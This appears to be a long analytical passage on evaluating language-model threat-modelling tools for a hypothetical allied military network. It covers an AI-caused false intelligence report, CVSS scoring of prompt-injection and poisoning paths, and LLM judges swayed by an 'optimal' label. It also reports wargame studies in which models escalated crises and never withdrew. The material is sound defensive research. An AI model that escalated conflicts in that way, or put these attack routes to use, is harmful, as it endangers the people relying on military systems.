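In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, the US military circulated an intelligence report that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed the episode for CNN that September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. According to Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship*, an analyst at Special Operations Command had entered intelligence about the ship's cargo manifest into a chatbot. The system combined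 open sources with classified signals intelligence and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to format the findings as a standard intelligence report.

Aircraft were already in the air and armed personnel were preparing to board the ship when officials examined the report more closely and found the mistake. One source told CNN that it "almost started a war". The account depends on CNN's unnamed sources, and the Pentagon did not respond to its questions. CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying or which chatbot the analyst had used.

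The episode involved no attack. In *The Pentagon, China, AI and PHANTOM-B*, Shostack (2026) classes it as overreliance, one of the threat types in his PHANTOM-B checklist for applications built around language models. STRIDE has no equivalent, because its six types describe what an attacker does to a system, not how much people trust the output. An analysis model that works only from STRIDE could therefore miss the problem. The coalition should list overreliance as a separate hazard and also examine it as the last step of many attack pathways, since an attacker who distorts a fuel summary succeeds only if a duty officer believes it.

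Shostack suggests asking whoever wrote a report whether they have checked the key facts and which parts came from AI. Officers were probably less likely to ask such questions about the false report because its format resembled that of documents they usually trust. For the morning summary, the coalition could go further and attach the original message to every statement about fuel. Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder* reports that, according to officials, no single standard exists for checking information produced by AI. If offices within one country check it differently, four allied forces will vary at least as much, so a single catch rate for the whole coalition would be misleading.

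The episode shows that a late check can work, but it provides little evidence of how often. People have a reason to investigate a near miss when aircraft are already flying. A false report that leads to a slightly worse supply plan might never attract attention, so public incidents can't provide the catch rate for the calculation.

### Methods that start from the mission

The US Department of Defense uses the term mission-based cyber risk assessment for methods that rank cyber threats by their effect on military missions. One is the cyber table-top exercise, a wargame conducted entirely through discussion. Operators explain how they would use a system to carry out a mission, and an opposing team proposes attacks on the system. The operators then work out how each attack would affect the mission and how they could continue. Afterwards, analysts rate the attacks for likelihood and mission impact.

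In an exercise for the coalition, the opposing team might present the pathway that begins with D's inflated report count. The duty officer might reply that whenever the summary shows low fuel, she telephones the depot to confirm the figure before sending a convoy. She has no reason to telephone when the summary shows plenty, so her check would miss a hidden shortage, which is what this attacker wants. A system description probably wouldn't include that detail, and she may never have thought of it as a weakness.

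NIST's guide to risk assessment, SP 800-30, last revised in 2012, covers more of the process but in less operational detail. Assessors identify who might cause harm and what they might do, then the weaknesses that would help them. For each event, they estimate likelihood and impact and combine the two into a level of risk. The guide divides the likelihood of a hostile act into the chance that somebody attempts it and the chance that the attempt does harm. This helps the coalition because the two estimates need different experts. Engineers can judge whether inflating a report count would alter the model, but only intelligence staff can judge whether an adversary is likely to try it.

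SP 800-30 offers a scale from very low to very high for rating likelihood and impact, and an example table for combining the two ratings. In that table, a threat with high likelihood and moderate impact is a moderate risk, and so is one with moderate likelihood and high impact. A frequent but less damaging attack can therefore tie with a rarer one that stops a battalion. Organisations may adapt the table, but any five-level table will produce many ties, which the coalition would have to settle by discussing the threats themselves.

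A language model can do much of the preparation for both methods by turning attack pathways into a first script for the opposing team, drafting the list of events, and collecting the evidence behind each rating. During an exercise, it could record which assumptions the operators rejected. It shouldn't supply the ratings for adversary intent or mission impact unless the people responsible have given it the basis for them. The form should allow "unknown", as with STRIDE labels, because a guess of "moderate" would look like a judgement.

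### Can a model predict what people would do?

Estimating consequences involves predicting how people will react, and wargame experiments give some evidence of how well language models do this. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth et al., 2024) compared teams drawn from 214 national security experts with teams simulated by language models in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models broadly agreed with the experts but differed significantly on particular actions. Changing the simulated players' characters made no significant difference, even when the prompt described them as pacifists or aggressive sociopaths. A model with this weakness would be unreliable for predicting whether a cautious duty officer would question a summary that a hurried one would accept.

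Other experiments had models make the decisions themselves. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) put five models in charge of simulated nations, and all five escalated conflicts in ways that were hard to predict. Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) had newer models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) play opposing leaders in nuclear crises. The models reasoned in sophisticated ways about their opponents, but none chose to accommodate the other side or withdraw, even under acute pressure.

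These results give the coalition a reason to check any scenario in which a small technical fault quickly leads to a major clash. The model may be describing a real danger or showing the same tendency to escalate. The results don't show that an analysis model would exaggerate consequences, because playing a national leader is very different from estimating the effect of a late convoy.

### Severity scores made for software flaws

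Security teams usually rank software flaws with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which gives each flaw a severity score from 0 to 10. *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (Nagaraja and Bahsi, 2026) combines CVSS with attack-defence trees, which are attack trees that also show defences, and applies the combination to a hypothetical healthcare assistant built around a language model. People built the trees without help from a language model, although Nagaraja and Bahsi suggest that one could draft them in future.

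Their framework separates how easy an attack is from how much harm it does. Each step in the tree receives an exploitability score:

E = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI

In CVSS, attack vector (AV) describes how close the attacker must get, from anywhere on the network to physical contact. Attack complexity (AC) describes how hard the attack is, privileges required (PR) describes the privileges the attacker needs beforehand, and user interaction (UI) describes whether a legitimate user has to take part. CVSS assigns a fixed number to each level of these metrics. An easy attack over the network that needs no privileges and no user involvement gets the maximum exploitability score, 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 3.89.

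To find these answers before the system exists, Nagaraja and Bahsi look for a published flaw that resembles each step and borrow its ratings. For prompt injection, the attacker first needs some control over what reaches the model:

| Way of controlling the input | Exploitability |
|---|---|
| Compromise a user's computer | 3.89 |
| Hijack a user's account | 2.84 |
| Be a malicious authorised user | 2.84 |
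| Intercept the web session | 2.22 |
| Steal an access key | 2.07 |

The attacker needs only one of these, so the framework takes the highest score, 3.89. Injecting the prompt also scores 3.89. Since the attacker must complete both stages, the path gets the lower of the two scores, also 3.89. The framework then adds a score for harm. For manipulated medical advice, Nagaraja and Bahsi rate the loss of integrity as high and the other kinds of harm as zero, which adds 3.60. The sum, 7.49, rounds up to 7.5.

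Adding harm only at the end is sensible. The coalition could do the same by giving a break-in at D one difficulty score and estimating a separate consequence for each use the intruder makes of it.

The framework also lets a team compare defences. Guardrails on the model's input reduced the path's exploitability from 3.89 to 2.22. Hardening all five ways of controlling the input reduced it to 1.62. Adding guardrails and human approval to that hardening didn't reduce it further, because the score depends only on the harder stage. Nagaraja and Bahsi consider this a practical advantage, since it discourages a team from duplicating protection. But an attacker who gets through the harder stage would still face the extra defences, so they have value that the score doesn't measure.

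#### What the scores leave out

Most of the attacks in the healthcare study scored around 7.5, including prompt injection and stealing patient data through a hijacked session. Nagaraja and Bahsi explain that the attacks they chose were mostly easy to carry out over a network and that each goal involved one kind of serious harm. They argue that how much each defence lowers the score matters more than the starting score. Those reductions help a team choose between defences for one attack, but the coalition couldn't use them to decide whether to deal first with a hidden fuel shortage or a leaked depot location, since both could score 7.5.

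CVSS also has no field for how often an attack works, so a hidden trigger that rarely succeeds could receive the same score as one that usually does. Nagaraja and Bahsi acknowledge other gaps. For example, they have to use ratings made for ordinary software to approximate attacks that run up a service's costs or trap software agents in endless loops, which makes different attacks look alike.

One of their rules can even make a system look safer when an attacker gains an option. The framework rates the injection step as simple or complex depending on which kind of route to it is more common, and it counts a tie as complex. Suppose an adversary has one simple route to controlling the shared model's input, and the path scores 3.89. If the coalition then discovers a second, complex route, the tie makes the framework treat the injection as complex and lower the path's score to 2.22, even though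 the simple route is no harder than before. Nagaraja and Bahsi call the tie rule conservative, but it underestimates the threat, which is the more dangerous error for a defender. The coalition should score each route separately and keep the highest result.

The framework's exploitability score accounts for human checks especially badly. It treats compulsory human approval as required user involvement, which changes one factor from 0.85 to 0.62 and lowers that step's exploitability by 27 percent, whether the reviewers catch half of the errors or nearly all of them. Alerts, logs and later audits don't change the score, because they don't make an individual attack harder. Nagaraja and Bahsi recommend them as separate measures. In the supply example, though, raising the catch rate from 50 to 80 percent removed 60 percent of the uncaught errors, so ranking threats by exploitability alone would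 leave out one of the most effective defences available to the headquarters.

### A risk method for allied mission networks

*Risk Evaluation Methodology for AI-enabled Cybersecurity in Federated Mission Networks* (Esteves, 2024) is closer to the military setting. Federated Mission Networks are a NATO concept for connecting allies' networks during an operation. "Federated" refers to the networks, and the members don't train a model together. Esteves, a Portuguese army officer, was concerned that AI tools for defending these networks could become weaknesses themselves if an adversary attacked or misled them.

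His method goes through the six STRIDE threat types for each tool and rates likelihood and impact, drawing on a rating method from OWASP, a non-profit organisation for software security. He applied it to nine tools, including the commercial products Cortex XDR and Darktrace. He assessed four in detail and the other five more briefly, based on their similarities to the first four. This saves time but can miss a threat if similar products differ in a setting that an attacker uses.

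With this method, the coalition can ask the same questions about every tool in a network that several nations share. Esteves also reports average risk for each tool and each STRIDE type, but these averages can hide a serious threat. Suppose the shared model has a risk of 9 for tampering and 1 for each of the other five types, on a scale of 1 to 9. Its average is 2.3, lower than that of a tool with a risk of 3 for every type, although the tampering risk may be the one that stops a convoy. The standard OWASP method also describes impact partly in business terms, such as financial damage and reputation. A coalition would have to replace these with effects on its own tasks, which means answering the earlier questions about decisions and reserves.

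### Letting language models choose the defences

Once the coalition has an attack graph, it could ask a language model which threats to spend its available money and staff on. In *Structured but Fragile*, Malacaria and Zhang (2026) tested four models on this kind of choice: ChatGPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4.1. They used seven attack graphs based on real types of attack, including ransomware and the compromise of industrial control systems. The smallest graph had 6 nodes and 2 paths to the attacker's target, and the largest had 30 nodes and 44 paths.

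The models had to choose defences within a budget to minimise the attacker's chance of success on the best remaining path. The best choice may leave out one of the strongest defences. Suppose the coalition can afford two of three measures, and an attacker would certainly succeed on an undefended route. Capping each member's share of the average reduces the chance of success through a corrupted update to 0.1, and testing each new version would multiply that chance by 0.2. Filtering incoming messages reduces the chance of success through prompt injection to 0.4. The cap and the tests are the strongest measures, and together they reduce the chance on the first route to 0.02, but the attacker would still be certain to succeed through prompt injection. With the cap and the filter, the attacker's best chance is 0.4.

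Malacaria and Zhang compared the models' choices with those of an exact mathematical solver. The models did nearly as well as the solver on the four simplest graphs, but clearly worse on the larger ones. The comparison was slightly unfair to the models, which were given only labels such as "high effectiveness, medium confidence", while the solver used numbers that Malacaria and Zhang had assigned to those labels. The solver's answer also depends on the accuracy of these numbers, and nobody had measured how effective the defences would be in practice.

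#### Judging other strategies

The four models also served as judges, rating strategies from 1 (very bad) to 6 (excellent) without knowing who had produced them. Malacaria and Zhang then removed information to see what the judges relied on. "Strongest first" below means buying the most effective defences until the money runs out, and "widest first" means preferring defences that apply to the most steps.

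| Strategy | Full information | Names of defences hidden | Names and graph hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solver's choice | 4.82 | 4.77 | 4.31 |
| Models' choices | 4.29–4.63 | 4.48–4.83 | 3.89–4.32 |
| Widest first | 3.91 | 3.86 | 2.93 |
| Strongest first | 3.55 | 3.77 | 5.42 |
| Deliberately poor | 1.76 | 1.82 | 2.36 |

Hiding the names made little difference, which suggests that the judges were using the graph and not just rewarding familiar products. Without the graph, they gave the highest rating to buying the strongest defences first, which was the mistake in the coalition example. If the coalition uses a model to rank threats or defences, it should give it the whole graph and not just a list.

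Even with the graph, the judges' ratings became less reliable as the graphs grew. On the smallest graph, the correlation between a strategy's calculated risk and its rating was −0.87, where −1 would mean that the judges always ranked lower-risk strategies higher. On the largest, it was only −0.27. Of the four models, Claude produced the strategies with the lowest calculated risk, but they received the lowest ratings. Malacaria and Zhang suspect that the judges marked Claude down for choosing defences that looked weak individually but worked well together.

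Labelling a strategy "optimal" could also change its rating. When Malacaria and Zhang gave the deliberately poor strategy this label, its average rating rose from 1.76 to 3.44, and it was rated higher than the solver's unlabelled choice in 26 percent of comparisons. The mislabelled strategy won 71 percent of the time in another version, where the prompt no longer mentioned risk reduction and the judges gave numerical scores instead of choosing from fixed categories. All four models were susceptible, so averaging their ratings would not remove the effect.

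This result is more reliable than the ratings themselves, which came from the same four models that had produced some of the strategies, with no independent human panel. The poor strategy was the same under its new label, so its quality can't explain the higher rating. The coalition should remove any label that states a judgment before it asks a model for a ranking. For example, if the documentation by A's engineers calls the aggregator "low risk", the model may repeat their opinion as its own finding. People can make a similar mistake, as did the officers who trusted a false claim formatted as an intelligence report.

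#### Plausible graphs of the wrong system

Malacaria and Zhang also asked the models to rebuild the attack graphs from partial information, which always included the correct number of nodes and links. When the models also had a full description of the scenario and a list of the defences, their graphs scored 7.57 out of 10 for overall fidelity to the original. When the only other information was the names of the defences, the graphs scored 6.03.

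The judges' ratings for the realism and coherence of the attack paths fell much less, from 9.11 to 8.54. As the model was given less information, its graphs resembled the real system less but were almost as convincing. This is a serious problem for a coalition whose members withhold parts of their system descriptions, because reviewers can't tell from a pathway's plausibility whether the model had enough information to write it.

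The models did better when they wrote software to solve the problem. Malacaria and Zhang asked each for a program to find the best set of defences, then ran the programs on 36 randomly generated graphs with 10 to 90 nodes. Whenever a program finished, its answer was optimal. With a 25-minute limit, ChatGPT's program ran out of time on one graph and Gemini's on seven, and all were much slower than the specialised solver. The coalition's graph would probably be small enough for either a model-written program or the specialised solver. Renaming the strategies doesn't change a program's answer, and the staff can change an uncertain figure and run it again. If the best choice changes when the catch rate falls from 80 to 50 percent, the coalition should measure the rate before it spends the money. Otherwise, it can act without knowing the exact rate.

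## Measuring how many threats the model misses

A program can choose the best defences only against the threats in its attack graph. If the analysis model never listed the false report count, the coalition will spend nothing on fixing it, however good the program is. The coalition therefore needs a rough estimate of how many threats the model missed.

### Scoring a list

Recall and precision both come from comparing the analysis model's list with a reference list. Suppose the reference list is the 11 threats sorted earlier by entry point, and the model names 12 threats to the coalition, 8 of which are on that list. Recall is 8/11, or 73 percent, because the model missed three known threats. Precision is 8/12, or 67 percent, because four of the threats it named aren't on the reference list.

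The coalition needs to measure both recall and precision. A model can get perfect recall by naming every conceivable threat, which gives reviewers too many false ones to check, or perfect precision by naming only prompt injection and missing ten threats. Misses are the worse error in threat design, because reviewers can delete false threats from the model's list, but the list doesn't show them what the model missed. The coalition should also record which threats the model missed, since recall gives a brief outage the same weight as a hidden trigger.

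Each of the four unmatched threats could be made up, or it could be real but missing from the reference list. For example, the model might list a real threat that somebody edits the morning summary on its way to the duty officer, along with a publicly accessible storage folder that the coalition doesn't have. A strict comparison counts both as errors. If specialists decide that one of the four is real, they add it to the reference list, which then has 12 threats. The model found 9 of them, so recall is 75 percent. Precision rises to 9/12, which is also 75 percent.

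*Extracting Threats from System Descriptions with LLMs* tested three language models on 24 system descriptions with 745 known threats, and the models named some plausible threats that weren't among the 745. A related problem arose in *Retrieval-Augmented LLMs for Security Incident Analysis* (2026), where models had to pick out signs of an attack, such as malicious web addresses, in 17 malware cases. Of the 141 signs that Claude named, 107 (76 percent) matched the published solutions. Several of the signs counted as the models' errors looked suspicious, so the true precision may be higher.

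However, adding a model's discoveries to the reference list biases its recall upward, because the model has already found every threat added. Threats missing from both the model's list and the reference list still don't count against it. To compare two models fairly, the coalition should add both models' confirmed discoveries to the reference list and then score both again.

A match also doesn't guarantee that the model described the threat usefully. Verreydt and colleagues point out that most evaluations rely on precision and recall, which don't measure usefulness. In one of their examples, a "threat" from the tool STRIDE GPT was actually advice to log all successful and failed login attempts.

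### How many threats people miss

A model with a recall of 50 percent may do at least as well as people. In *A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique*, Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen had 41 master's students in ten teams apply STRIDE to a system for publishing digital newspapers. The teams had about 50 pages of documentation and a textbook catalogue of threats, and they spent an average of 25 hours on the task. Two experts worked out which threats in the catalogue applied, about 60 for each team, and checked the teams' reports against them.

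| | Correct threats | Missed threats | Incorrect threats | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of ten teams | 21.1 | 38.7 | 4.9 | 81% | 36% |
| Team with highest recall | 53 | 2 | 15 | 78% | 96% |
| Team with lowest recall | 8 | 52 | 7 | 53% | 13% |

Most of what the students wrote was correct, but they missed nearly two thirds of the threats. Eight of the ten teams found 22 or fewer threats. The following year, four more teams analysed a version of the system with log-in and access controls and did slightly worse, with 76 percent precision and 31 percent recall. *A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants* (2022) notes that the results are similar to those for one STRIDE variant in a later controlled experiment, although the conditions differed too much for a direct comparison.

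Teams that worked longer didn't find more threats. The students also rated the work easy or normal in difficulty and seemed unaware of how much they had missed. A coalition therefore shouldn't treat its specialists' confidence in a list as evidence that the list is complete.

The students overlooked most of the threats that applied, even though they had the catalogue in front of them. Scandariato and colleagues saw no particular threat that kept being forgotten, and suspected that the number of threats had overwhelmed the teams. This is a good argument for using a language model, which can work through a long catalogue without getting tired. But a threat counted as correct only if it matched an item in the catalogue, so the study didn't measure whether people can find threats that no catalogue lists, which may include the false report count.

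Professionals might do better than students. The coalition could find out by giving its own specialists the same description the analysis model received and a fixed number of hours, then scoring both lists the same way.

### How many threats language models miss

*A comparative benchmark study of LLM-based threat elicitation tools* (Mollaeefar, Raciti and colleagues, 2025) makes the most direct comparison with people. It evaluated 56 threat models that six tools had generated for two applications involving biometric authentication, such as face login, against four baselines built from the work of novice and expert human threat modellers. The tools' threats were somewhat similar to the human ones, but performance was low, especially on the threats that experts had found. The wording of the prompts affected performance about as much as the underlying language model's reasoning ability did.

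A reference list written by people also leaves out any threats they missed. Adamov and colleagues avoided this problem by testing ThreMoLIA on two applications deliberately made vulnerable for security training. AzureGoat, a cloud application, had 7 known weaknesses, and VulnBank, a banking application with an AI customer support agent, had 63. For comparison, they also ran Microsoft's Threat Modeling Tool, which derives threats from a data flow diagram without a language model. The tools received diagrams and descriptions but not the lists of weaknesses. An expert counted a weakness as covered if at least one threat in a tool's output described it or the condition that made it exploitable.

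| Application | Tool | Weaknesses covered |
|---|---|---|
| AzureGoat | ThreMoLIA | 7 of 7 (100%) |
| AzureGoat | Microsoft | 4 of 7 (57%) |
| VulnBank | ThreMoLIA, diagram only | 46 of 63 (73%) |
| VulnBank | ThreMoLIA, some documentation | 54 of 63 (86%) |
| VulnBank | ThreMoLIA, more documentation | 52 of 63 (83%) |
| VulnBank | ThreMoLIA, both documented versions merged | 58 of 63 (92%) |
| VulnBank | Microsoft | 35 of 63 (56%) |

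Microsoft's tool missed all ten weaknesses in VulnBank's AI support agent, while the best ThreMoLIA versions found all ten. Of the other 53 weaknesses, the merged ThreMoLIA result included 48 (91 percent) and Microsoft's tool found 35 (66 percent). ThreMoLIA's lead therefore doesn't come only from the AI weaknesses, though its merged result combines multiple runs and Microsoft's comes from one.

The AzureGoat result is limited evidence that the tool misses few threats, because the test included only seven weaknesses. A tool with a 65 percent chance of finding each weakness would still find all seven about one time in twenty.

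The test is also a weak measure of precision, because the coverage score has no penalty for extra threats and a tool could improve it by writing a longer list. Adamov and colleagues rightly argue that a threat with no matching weakness can still be valid, but the coalition's reviewers would have to read all the extra threats. Both applications are public, so they may also have been in the training data of GPT-5, the model behind ThreMoLIA. Adamov and colleagues renamed them to reduce this risk, but a model could still recognise an application from its structure, much as a detailed description can identify a car in GARAGE's withheld-incident test.

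ThreMoLIA's high coverage may be consistent with the low performance in the biometric benchmark. Training applications mostly contain well-known kinds of flaws, whereas experts on biometric log-in may think of unusual ones. The matching also differed, because a person judged ThreMoLIA's threats and software compared the biometric ones. A federated military system is probably more like the biometric case, because many of its threats depend on its unusual design.

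Results for banking systems are consistent with the biometric benchmark. In *ThreatModeling-LLM* (2024), three existing approaches all had precision below 0.6 and recall below 0.30. The paper's own system, a small Llama model tuned for the task, exceeded 0.70 on both. But the scores also depended on how well each tool matched threats to codes in a NIST catalogue of security controls, so a tool could lose marks even when it identified a real threat.

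#### Four prompts for STRIDE GPT

Batista (2025), in *Assessing the Effectiveness of Large Language Models in Automated Threat Modeling*, examined whether better prompts would help STRIDE GPT. She studied SUNDIAL, a platform for sustainability data at a Portuguese engineering institute, and wrote a reference list of 17 threats to it. Three language models then generated threats using four prompts:

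- **Default:** the tool's own prompt, which asks for three or four threats of each STRIDE type.
- **Step by step:** the default followed by an instruction to identify the system's entry points, assets and trust boundaries, then improve the list.
- **Examples to avoid:** the default followed by six overly generic threats and an instruction to replace any like them.
- **Combined:** both additions.

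Each model ran each prompt three times. Gemini 1.5 Pro, one of the three models, also scored all the results from 1 to 5 by comparing them with the reference list. The next table shows Batista's scores averaged over the six STRIDE types.

| Prompt | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 2.83 | 3.23 | 3.49 |
| Step by step | 2.65 | 3.40 | 3.17 |
| Examples to avoid | 2.74 | 3.30 | 3.32 |
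| Combined | 2.65 | 3.19 | 3.45 |

The combined prompt produced the highest single score for three of the six types of threat, but on average it did slightly worse than the default prompt. Batista nevertheless concludes that it was the most effective for most types. The choice of language model mattered more than the prompt, and both newer models scored better than Gemini 1.5 Pro under every prompt.

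Scores also varied by threat type, averaging 3.67 for spoofing but only 2.60 for tampering. The low tampering score is worrying for the coalition because poisoning is a form of tampering. However, the reference list had only two tampering threats, outdated software and insecure settings, so a model that named other real ways to tamper with SUNDIAL would have received a low score.

These scores can't be converted into a number of missed threats because each one combines three measures. Coverage of the reference list's targets, weaknesses and attacks counted for 60 percent, overall consistency with the list for 30 percent, and technical plausibility, where nearly everything scored well, for 10 percent. A coalition that wants to know which threats its analysis model missed has to match the model's threats to a reference list one by one.

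### Matching threats automatically

Two people can describe the same threat in completely different words, so counting missed threats requires deciding which descriptions match. Researchers often automate this decision, and the choice of method can reverse the results.

**Word overlap** is the simplest method. BLEU and ROUGE scores measure how many words or short phrases two texts share, so they miss matches between differently worded threats. Batista gives the example of "the logs are missing" and "a lack of comprehensive audit logging", which describe the same weakness but share almost no words. Under the default prompt, her average BLEU scores were all 0.04 or lower on a scale from 0 to 1.

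**Comparison of meaning** measures how close two texts are using the same kind of number lists as retrieval. Mollaeefar and colleagues used it for their 56 threat models, which would have been slow to compare by hand. It can match different wordings of one idea, but it can also match different threats that sound alike. "An intruder alters D's reports" and "an intruder alters D's update" are almost identical sentences, but they describe different threats because the aggregator can check the update and only D can inspect its reports. Evaluators also have to choose how close two texts must be to count as a match, and a looser threshold raises recall even though the model has found no more threats.

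**A language model as judge** decides whether two texts describe the same threat, or scores their similarity. It can consider the system and explain its decision, but it may match a vague threat to several specific ones. For instance, it could match "an attacker poisons the shared model" to poisoned outside text, altered reports and a hidden trigger. Counting all three as found would raise recall by 27 percentage points on the coalition's list of 11.

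Batista scored the models' output with BERTScore, which compares meaning, and with a judge model, Gemini 1.5 Pro. With the default prompt, BERTScore ranked Gemini 1.5 Pro first for five of the six STRIDE threat types, but the judge ranked it last for five. The judge therefore doesn't appear to have favoured its own output, although a weaker model may not judge stronger ones reliably.

The judge can also penalise a model for naming a real threat that is not on the reference list. One of Gemini 1.5 Pro's spoofing threats was that an attacker could trick the institute's staff into revealing the passwords for its private network. This could happen, but the reference list covered only stolen session tokens and intercepted log-in links. Batista says the threat lowered the score because it was too generic. Her criticism is fair if the aim is to find threats specific to SUNDIAL, but the score then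 measures originality as well as recall.

Automatic methods can be reliable for some kinds of threat and unreliable for others. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) used a classifier to sort incidents into ten categories of risk, and people checked 323 of its decisions. Precision was 93 percent in the two best categories. In the worst, which covers weaknesses in the embeddings used for retrieval, it was 13 percent, so about seven in eight incidents filed there didn't belong. Sorting incidents is a different task from matching threats, but the coalition should also check a sample of matches for every entry point, because a single average could hide a complete failure on, say, threats to the aggregator.

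For a short list, the coalition may not need to automate the matching. Comparing 12 threats with 11 reference entries takes 132 decisions, most of them obvious. People can make such decisions consistently, at least when they have clear criteria. The two experts in the newspaper study reviewed 260 threats independently and disagreed on fewer than 4 percent. The coalition's criteria could require a match to have the same mechanism, entry point and attacker access, and allow each generated threat to match at most one entry.

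### Estimating threats that nobody has found

A reference list can't reveal threats that its writers also missed. Capture-recapture, a method that biologists use to count animals, estimates how many there are from the overlap between two searches. To count the fish in a lake, a biologist catches some, marks them and releases them. If half the fish in a second catch have marks, the first catch was probably about half the population.

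Suppose one run of the analysis model finds 30 real threats and a second finds 24, with 18 in common. The second run found 18 of the 30 threats from the first, or 60 percent. If it also found 60 percent of all the threats that exist, the total is 24 / 0.6 = 40. In general,

N = (n₁ × n₂) / m = (30 × 24) / 18 = 40

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers found by each run, m is the number in common and N is the estimated total. Together the runs found 30 + 24 − 18 = 36 different threats, so about 4 remain unseen.

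The calculation assumes that finding a threat in one run doesn't make it more or less likely to turn up in the other. Two runs of the same model will probably break this assumption, because they tend to miss the same threats. Suppose there are really 60 threats, and the model can never find 20 of them, perhaps because they depend on how allied headquarters work. The first run finds 75 percent of the other 40, which is 30, and the second finds 60 percent, which is 24. If the runs are otherwise independent, they have 40 × 0.75 × 0.6 = 18 in common. These are the same figures as in the first example, so the estimate is still 40, but the runs have missed 24 threats instead of 4.

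Even partial blind spots can make the estimate too low. If there are 60 threats, and each run finds 90 percent of the 30 easy ones and 10 percent of the 30 hard ones, each run finds 30 on average, with about 25 in common. The estimated total is then only about 37. Because both runs mostly find the easy threats, their large overlap makes the search look nearly complete.

The VulnBank test provides a real example because the number of known weaknesses is 63. The two documented versions of ThreMoLIA covered 54 and 52 weaknesses, and the merged result covered 58. If merging simply pooled their findings, they had 54 + 52 − 58 = 48 in common. The estimated total is then 54 × 52 / 48 = 58.5. This is only 7 percent too low as an estimate of the total, but it suggests that half a weakness remained unseen when the real number was five. (The two versions received different amounts of documentation,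 so they weren't identical searches.)

Other mistakes push the estimate up. If reviewers fail to recognise three of the 18 shared threats because the wording differs, the overlap falls to 15 and the estimate rises to 48. Invented threats also raise the estimate, since each run tends to invent different ones. The coalition should remove invented threats and check the matches before calculating the estimate.

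Even then, the estimate is better evidence that the search should continue than that it can stop. An estimate of 15 unseen threats almost certainly means the search is incomplete, but an estimate of one may mean either that the model found nearly everything or that it just found the same easy threats twice. Comparing the model's list with one that specialists made separately would be a better test, provided the specialists don't miss the same threats.

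### What a military benchmark would need

No published benchmark seems to exist for finding threats to federated military systems. *ACSE-Eval* covers cloud infrastructure, and the other tests described here cover civilian applications. The coalition can't assume that a model that found 92 percent of the flaws in a training application would do as well on the coalition's network, so it would have to build a benchmark or persuade an alliance to build one.

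The benchmark should describe several fictional federations, because a threat's importance depends on how the federation is set up. In one, the largest member might host the aggregator, as A does. In another, a neutral organisation might host it, or the members might share commercial training text. Using more federations would also add threats to the test, which would make the results more precise. If a model's true recall is 80 percent, chance would typically move its score by about 12 percentage points on a list of 11 threats, but by about 4 on a list of 100.

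Some descriptions should come in pairs that differ in one safeguard. For example, one version might let members declare any number of reports, while the other fixes each member's weight. A model that flags false report counts in both is probably repeating a familiar threat without checking whether it applies. Comparing the two answers would measure precision more cleanly than asking reviewers whether each threat sounds reasonable, since even a bad threat model can convince a non-expert, as Shostack + Friends warn.

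Specialists from different countries should write the reference lists separately and then combine them. Each entry needs the mechanism, the entry point, the access the attacker requires and the operational consequence. If an entry says only "poisoning", a model gets credit just for using that word. Recording the operational consequence would let the coalition report separately how many of the missed threats could stop a convoy and how many would only delay a summary.

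Engineers could confirm that the listed threats are real by building a small working federation with planted flaws, as in AzureGoat and VulnBank. It could use four ordinary servers, a small language model and invented supply reports, so nobody would need to share secret data. But planted flaws cover only dangers the builders thought of, so some entries on the list should come from attacks that a separate team discovers in the test system.

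The organisers would have to keep at least part of the benchmark private, because a public benchmark may end up in the training data of later models. Members could hold the private part on their own networks and release only the scores. They would also have to replace it after testing an outside supplier's model on it, unless they are confident that the supplier doesn't keep the text.

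## What repeated runs, other models and human experts add

If tests show that the analysis model misses threats, the coalition can run it again, add other models or bring in specialists. These methods find different threats, but even together they miss some.

### Running the same model again

A language model chooses its words partly at random, so two runs on the same system description produce different lists of threats. The differences can be large in related security work. *Evaluating LLMs for Real-World Web Vulnerability Detection* (2026) gave each model the same code and prompt three times, and no model produced consistent results. Gemini came close, but some others were about as consistent as a coin flip in finding the known flaw.

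*Agentic Security* (2026), a review of AI tools for testing a system's defences, explains why turning down the randomness doesn't make runs fully repeatable. Two runs match completely only if every one of their many small choices comes out the same way. If a run has 200 choices and each has a 99 percent chance of repeating, two runs match completely only 13 percent of the time (0.99²⁰⁰). Taking choices away from the model helps more, for instance by sorting files with a fixed rule. The coalition can likewise fix the components and questions in advance, as in the STRIDE grid.

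Some variation is useful, though, because a second run that repeated the first exactly would add nothing. Take the earlier case of 60 threats, 20 of which the model can never find, and suppose each run finds 60 percent of the other 40. On average, the runs would go like this:

| Run | New threats | Total found |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24.0 | 24.0 |
| 2 | 9.6 | 33.6 |
| 3 | 3.8 | 37.4 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 39.0 |
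| 5 | 0.6 | 39.6 |

The fifth run adds almost nothing, yet 20 threats are still missing. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) also counts new items per run, to check whether models have run out of ways to solve mathematics problems. The coalition could use this count to decide when to stop paying for runs, but not to conclude that its list of threats is complete.

Real runs may stop finding new threats even sooner. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested reviews of 30 Korean-language programs, tutorials and presentation scripts that contained 150 planted errors. Claude Opus 4.6, which had also written the material, found 56 of the errors in one review. A second review raised the total by only 8, to 64. Both reviews began in a new session, which seems to matter. When Claude instead reviewed its work twice in the same session it had written it in, the second review had an F1 of 22 percent,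 compared with 29 percent for reviews in a new session. The coalition should therefore start each run in a new session instead of just asking the model whether it has missed anything.

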